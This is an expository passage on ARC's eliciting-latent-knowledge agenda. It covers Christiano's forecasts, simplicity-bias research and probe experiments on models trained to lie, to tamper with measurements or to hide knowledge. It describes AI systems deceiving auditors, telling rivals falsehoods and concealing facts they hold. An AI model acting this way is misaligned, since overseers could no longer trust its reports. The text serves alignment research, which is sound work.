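David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, became sceptical of the programme and set out his reasons in the series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). One problem is deciding what to explain, because the search for an explanation has limited resources and must use them on what matters to the model's behaviour. In the post on finding explanations, Matolcsi argues that explaining anything interesting depends on solving this problem, which seems extremely hard and which nobody knows how to solve. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended the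 series to readers who want to understand the objections.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and explained the decision in *Returning to ARC*. The programme rests on two bets, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and that finding these explanations is about as easy as finding the phenomena. Christiano thinks the first is very likely to be true but gives the second less than even odds. ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies.

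A commenter objected that an account of the network's computation can't supply the standard for judging whether a system serves someone's purposes, because that depends on the person and the circumstances. ARC does need to get such a standard from elsewhere, and Winer calls this the most neglected part of its agenda.

A version of the human simulator also appears in Christiano's replies to other commenters. One could ask an estimator how likely an investigation of an incident would be to find something horribly wrong. The estimate should rise when a model tries to take control. But if the model could deceive the investigators too, the correct estimate would stay low. Christiano thought good answers to such questions would give researchers most of what they want, but that they would eventually have to ask about the causes of what people observe.

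### The 2021 forecasts

In 2021 Christiano gave about a 50 per cent chance that the worst-case problem has a solution, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the situation. He and his colleagues were also optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either solving the problem or understanding clearly why it is hard.

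After the contest, one of the organisers put the chance of a full solution at perhaps one in three. After about nine months of work, they had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not found a fundamental obstacle. Nobody has since found a worst-case solution, but one may still exist, so the 50 per cent forecast could still be right. The forecast for the first year is hard to score because it left "qualitative change" undefined. ARC did change its approach, but that is weaker evidence of progress than a penalty that survives the breaker would be.

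When the Alignment Research Center later set out its three tasks, it expected significant progress within six months on defining explanations and on checking whether a behaviour happens for the reason an explanation gives. In June 2026, Winer could not say how that check would work.

In 2026 Christiano gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. This isn't directly comparable with the 50 per cent from 2021, which had no deadline and didn't depend on who found the solution. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, also reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach gives people better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. If ARC's bet fails, Christiano sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

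## Whether evidence from trained networks can exclude a candidate

In 2021 and 2022, builders and breakers argued about the complexity and speed of candidate models, which nobody had measured. A builder can also cite experiments on real networks. If training reliably finds simple functions, or if reporters trained on easy cases reliably keep telling the truth on harder ones, the builder may ask the judge to reject the human simulator as implausible.

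### Which kind of simplicity networks favour

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied yes-or-no functions of seven bits. Such a function has 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 outputs describes it completely. They measured its complexity K by how far a Lempel–Ziv method, which looks for repeated patterns, can compress that string. They then gave a ten-layer network random weights 10⁸ times and recorded which function it computed. The probability of a function f stayed below roughly

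2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants, so complex functions were exponentially unlikely.

They also trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any given set of 64 labels. Across 1,000 random starts, networks with small initial weights typically settled on a function simpler than the target. When the initial weights were eight times as spread out, the networks typically settled on functions more complex than the target and did much worse on simple targets.

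The networks with large initial weights were still strongly biased towards simple functions. Before training, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, so the complex functions were still more likely in total. A judge therefore can't infer from a bias towards simple functions that training will find the simplest function that fits.

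Mingard and colleagues saw a similar pattern in networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs. They had to switch to another measure, the density of the boundaries between a network's classes, because nobody can list a network's outputs for every possible image. The same problem would arise with a reporter, since even one with only 100 yes-or-no inputs would have a string of outputs about 10³⁰ bits long.

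For transformers, the networks behind current language models, researchers often measure simplicity by sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. The parity of five bits, which records whether an odd number of them are 1, has a sensitivity of 5. Their majority has a sensitivity of 1.875, since flipping a bit changes the result only when the other four are tied.

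In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs on data with randomly flipped input bits. LSTMs are an older design with less of a bias towards low sensitivity. On majority functions with modest noise, the median transformer beat the best LSTM. On random functions of a few bits, the transformers usually failed to learn the true function, even though they predicted the noisy data almost as well as possible. Peters and colleagues blame the simplicity bias, which can favour a wrong function over the true one because the best predictor of noisy data is usually less sensitive than the true function.

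Sensitivity and description length can also rank functions differently. The parity of 20 bits has a one-line program but a sensitivity of 20. A random function of ten of those bits needs a table of 1,024 entries but has a sensitivity of only about 5.

It isn't clear which of the two reporters is less sensitive. The human simulator's answers depend only on the footage and the actions, so changes elsewhere in the predictor never affect them. But the person it simulates may base a conclusion on a few pixels, while the predictor may record the diamond in thousands of nodes, so that changing one node hardly affects the translator.

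One result is more directly about description length. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that transformers learn the shortest RASP program that fits the training data. RASP is a programming language designed to describe what transformers compute. To use this finding in a ruling, a judge would need to know the lengths of both reporters when written in RASP.

The preference can also change with the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes networks moving from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the training set grows. This doesn't help the builder much, because extra data counts against a shortcut only if the shortcut makes errors, and the human simulator makes none on correctly labelled questions.

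### Whether networks favour less computation

None of these measures counts running time. Every function in the seven-bit experiments ran on the same ten layers, so the results can't show a preference for fast ones. The closest evidence is a 2024 proof, cited in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), that a disproportionately large share of the possible weight settings in a wide network compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A narrower network performs fewer operations, so random weights favour functions that can be computed with fewer operations.

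*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates circuit size to the weights of residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. For functions that are hard enough to approximate, minimising a certain weighted sum of the weights' sizes would give a function with a nearly minimal circuit, though in the worst case this means the square of the smallest possible size. In the earlier example of a circuit prior, the simulator had 200,000 gates and the translator had 1,050,000. Ignoring constant factors, the guarantee would allow any reporter with up to 40 billion gates, so it can't exclude either one. Jacot also leaves a proof that gradient descent gets close to the minimum for future work.

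Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a similar theorem in which program length takes the place of circuit size. It concerns looped transformers, which apply the same layer again and again, with weights stored at a fixed precision. If the shortest program for a function has K bits, the smallest weight norm that can produce the function grows in proportion to

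K / log₂ K

as K increases. Running time doesn't appear in the formula, because repeating a layer requires no new weights.

The architecture may determine which reporter a penalty on weights favours. With the large predictor, the simulator is shorter than the translator but slower. In a looped transformer, K / log₂ K is about 1,400 for the simulator (K = 20,000 bits) and 3,200 for the translator (K = 50,000 bits), so the penalty favours the simulator. In an ordinary residual network, each further layer needs its own weights, so the penalty may favour the faster translator.

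Even that conclusion assumes that training finds the best possible weights. Musat limits the connection with program length to this global optimum. In experiments by Abudy and colleagues, penalising the size of the weights pushed networks away from perfect solutions.

### Reporters trained on cases that people trust

Experiments with probes bear more directly on the dispute over reporters. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Researchers train it on cases with trustworthy labels, then test it on cases where the network's answers, or the sensors, are wrong. They usually score a probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 0 means the probe ranks every false case above every true one.

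An early study, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), gave builders some encouragement. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors if it mentioned Bob. In one set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best kind of probe recovered 75 per cent of the gap in AUROC between a probe that follows Bob and one that follows the truth. On questions no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89 per cent.

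Measurement tampering proved more difficult. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) simulated a vault in Python, where a robber and a protector run code on a list that contains a diamond. Three print statements act as sensors for the shine, hardness and name of the vault's contents. In 5,000 trusted programs, the sensors always match the truth. In about one in ten of another 20,000 programs, all three sensors report a diamond that is gone. A reporter trained on the trusted programs can therefore learn either whether the diamond is there or whether all the sensors indicate that it is.

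Several techniques beat the simple baselines on this task, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true labels. Another of the four datasets contains stories about an AI system that must make a profit and sometimes deceives its auditors instead. On that dataset, probes trained on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank faked successes above real ones.

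Roger and colleagues expected training on trusted cases to work when the truth is easier to compute than the combined sensor reading and the untrusted cases are not too different from the trusted ones. This resembles the builder's argument from speed, but they give no figures for computation that would test it.

In a game from a more recent paper, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a language model sees a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, which are the trusted cases, the truth and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be tracking either. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the expected answer must add up to 1.

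| Model, trained by reward | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on allies and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, larger steps or batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The scores are for the last layer, and each run had about 150 test cases with rivals. In the first two rows, the probe trained on allies ranks the truth almost exactly backwards. The last two models had learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit. The two Llama models started from the same network and differed in step size and batch size, yet their probes generalised in opposite directions.

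The last column isn't a solution for the builder because it requires true labels for the rival cases, which correspond to the tampering that people can't label. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may just be reading a stored copy.

Both studies of lying models do support one part of the builder's case. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. In Jayabahu's game, probes trained only on allies also ranked the truth perfectly at some earlier layers, even in models where they failed at the last layer. This fits the idea that a predictor computes what happened before it computes what people will see or hear.

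But other things matter besides computation order. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use easy labelled questions or no labels. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to pick the correct solution of two to a maths problem. When the prompt also said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods. When the prompts asked whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts.

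Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods pick whichever feature is most salient to the model. Salience is different from both description length and running time. A character's opinion is also the sort of thing a human simulator would report.

Training results also vary by chance. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, rewarded a model for agreeing with wrong sums but told it how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they described an evaluator who could not be swayed. The model accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong sums on average, against 47.9 per cent after ordinary training. The nine runs differed only in their random seeds, yet three failed to improve. Even the six runs that improved don't show that the model became honest, since predicting what a strict evaluator would reward gives the same answers as checking the sum.

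In all these experiments, the researchers know the hidden fact. This includes *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, in which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to elicit the fact was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. A human simulator with enough evidence could report such a fact correctly, because people understand it.

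*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the labels reflect what people know, which may differ from what the model knows. A high score on those labels is therefore consistent with both reporters. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

### Penalties on real reporters

None of these studies varies a penalty on a reporter's size, depth or running time to see whether the reporter becomes honest or simulates a human. Some restrict the reporter in other ways, such as by using a linear probe. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of activations, so it can't run a person's inference itself and can report human beliefs only if the network has already computed them. The 2023 successes with linear probes are therefore weak evidence about a larger reporter that could contain its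 own model of a person.

Many probes also have a penalty on their squared weights, which Christiano and colleagues used to measure complexity in their sample code. Mallen and colleagues fixed the penalty's strength at 0.001 for their standard probes, and Jayabahu used one setting in the main experiments. A single setting is not enough to tell whether the penalty affected which reporter emerged.

Mallen and colleagues' rule for choosing a layer is the closest thing to a penalty on late results. They take the earliest layer whose probe achieves at least 95 per cent of the best probe's advantage over guessing on the training distribution. They adopted the rule because middle layers generalised better, and they apply it only after the probes are trained, so it does not affect the training.

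They also compared fully fine-tuned models with models fine-tuned by LoRA, which makes only a small, restricted change to the weights. Their probes recovered 53 per cent of the gap on average in the fully fine-tuned models and 56 per cent in the LoRA models. But LoRA restricts the model being examined, so the comparison doesn't test a penalty on the reporter.

In an experiment that didn't involve reporters, Peters and colleagues built training data that a wrong function fits about as well as the right one. Transformers learned the wrong function, and adding a penalty on high sensitivity let them escape it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) develops a training objective for transformers based on description length, which a builder could try on a reporter.

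The Game of Life would be a good place to test this, because researchers could write both reporters by hand and so know each one's length and running time. They could then train reporters with different penalties, make the objects larger, and see whether training switches from the translator to the simulator at the predicted size. A switch at that size would give a judge some reason to trust calculated penalties in a round. Otherwise, claims about which reporter has the lower penalty would need more support.

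### From a measured bias to a ruling

To exclude the human simulator, the builder has to show that it is more complex than the translator on the measure the experiment used. Suppose the bias is exactly 2^−K, where K is description length, and holds in networks of any size. The translator is 15,000 bits shorter with the small predictor, and so 2^15,000 times as likely, but with the large predictor the simulator is 30,000 bits shorter and so 2^30,000 times as likely. The breaker will choose the large predictor, so stronger evidence of a simplicity bias strengthens the breaker's case.

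The same evidence is more useful against the reporter that says "banana" in 2022. Its 40 extra bits make it about a trillion times less likely than the translator, regardless of the predictor, so experiments like Mingard's support excluding it. However, there could be up to a trillion different exceptions of that length, and the reporters that have them might together be as likely as the translator. The evidence can exclude an exception that the breaker names, but it can't show that training will produce a reporter without exceptions.

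A builder can fairly say that a measured assumption about training is better than a guess. The breaker chooses the predictor and the humans, but the builder can specify the reporter's architecture, initial weights and training method, so it can promise to use settings that experimenters have tested.

The breaker can reply that future reporters may differ from the ones in the experiments, which is enough under the worst-case standard. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found that the bias depends on design choices, especially the activation function, which determines how each artificial neuron responds to its input. In Mingard's experiments it also depended on the spread of the initial weights. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that the general theory of prediction by short programs doesn't justify the prior that Mingard and colleagues measured, so researchers have to study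 the assumptions built into each kind of network. A promise to keep the tested settings would rule out changes in architecture, but the reporter could still be far larger than the tested networks and read a far stranger predictor.

Experiments can help the breaker more than the builder. One trained network that follows the expected answer shows that training can produce such a network, but even many networks that track the truth don't settle what happens in untested cases. Given the results of Roger and Jayabahu, a builder who trains only on trusted cases can't dismiss as implausible a reporter that follows sensors or expected answers. The breaker still has to justify proposing the full human simulator, because working out what a well-informed person would believe takes much more computation than copying three sensors or an answer the model is about to give.

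Under the worst-case standard, the judge can use an experiment to choose the measure of cost, but the honest reporter must still have the lower cost in every test case. The evidence can count for more in Demski's version of the game, where a builder may argue that failure is improbable. The builder should then state which measure the experiment used, how large the networks were, and why the translator has the lower cost in the disputed case.
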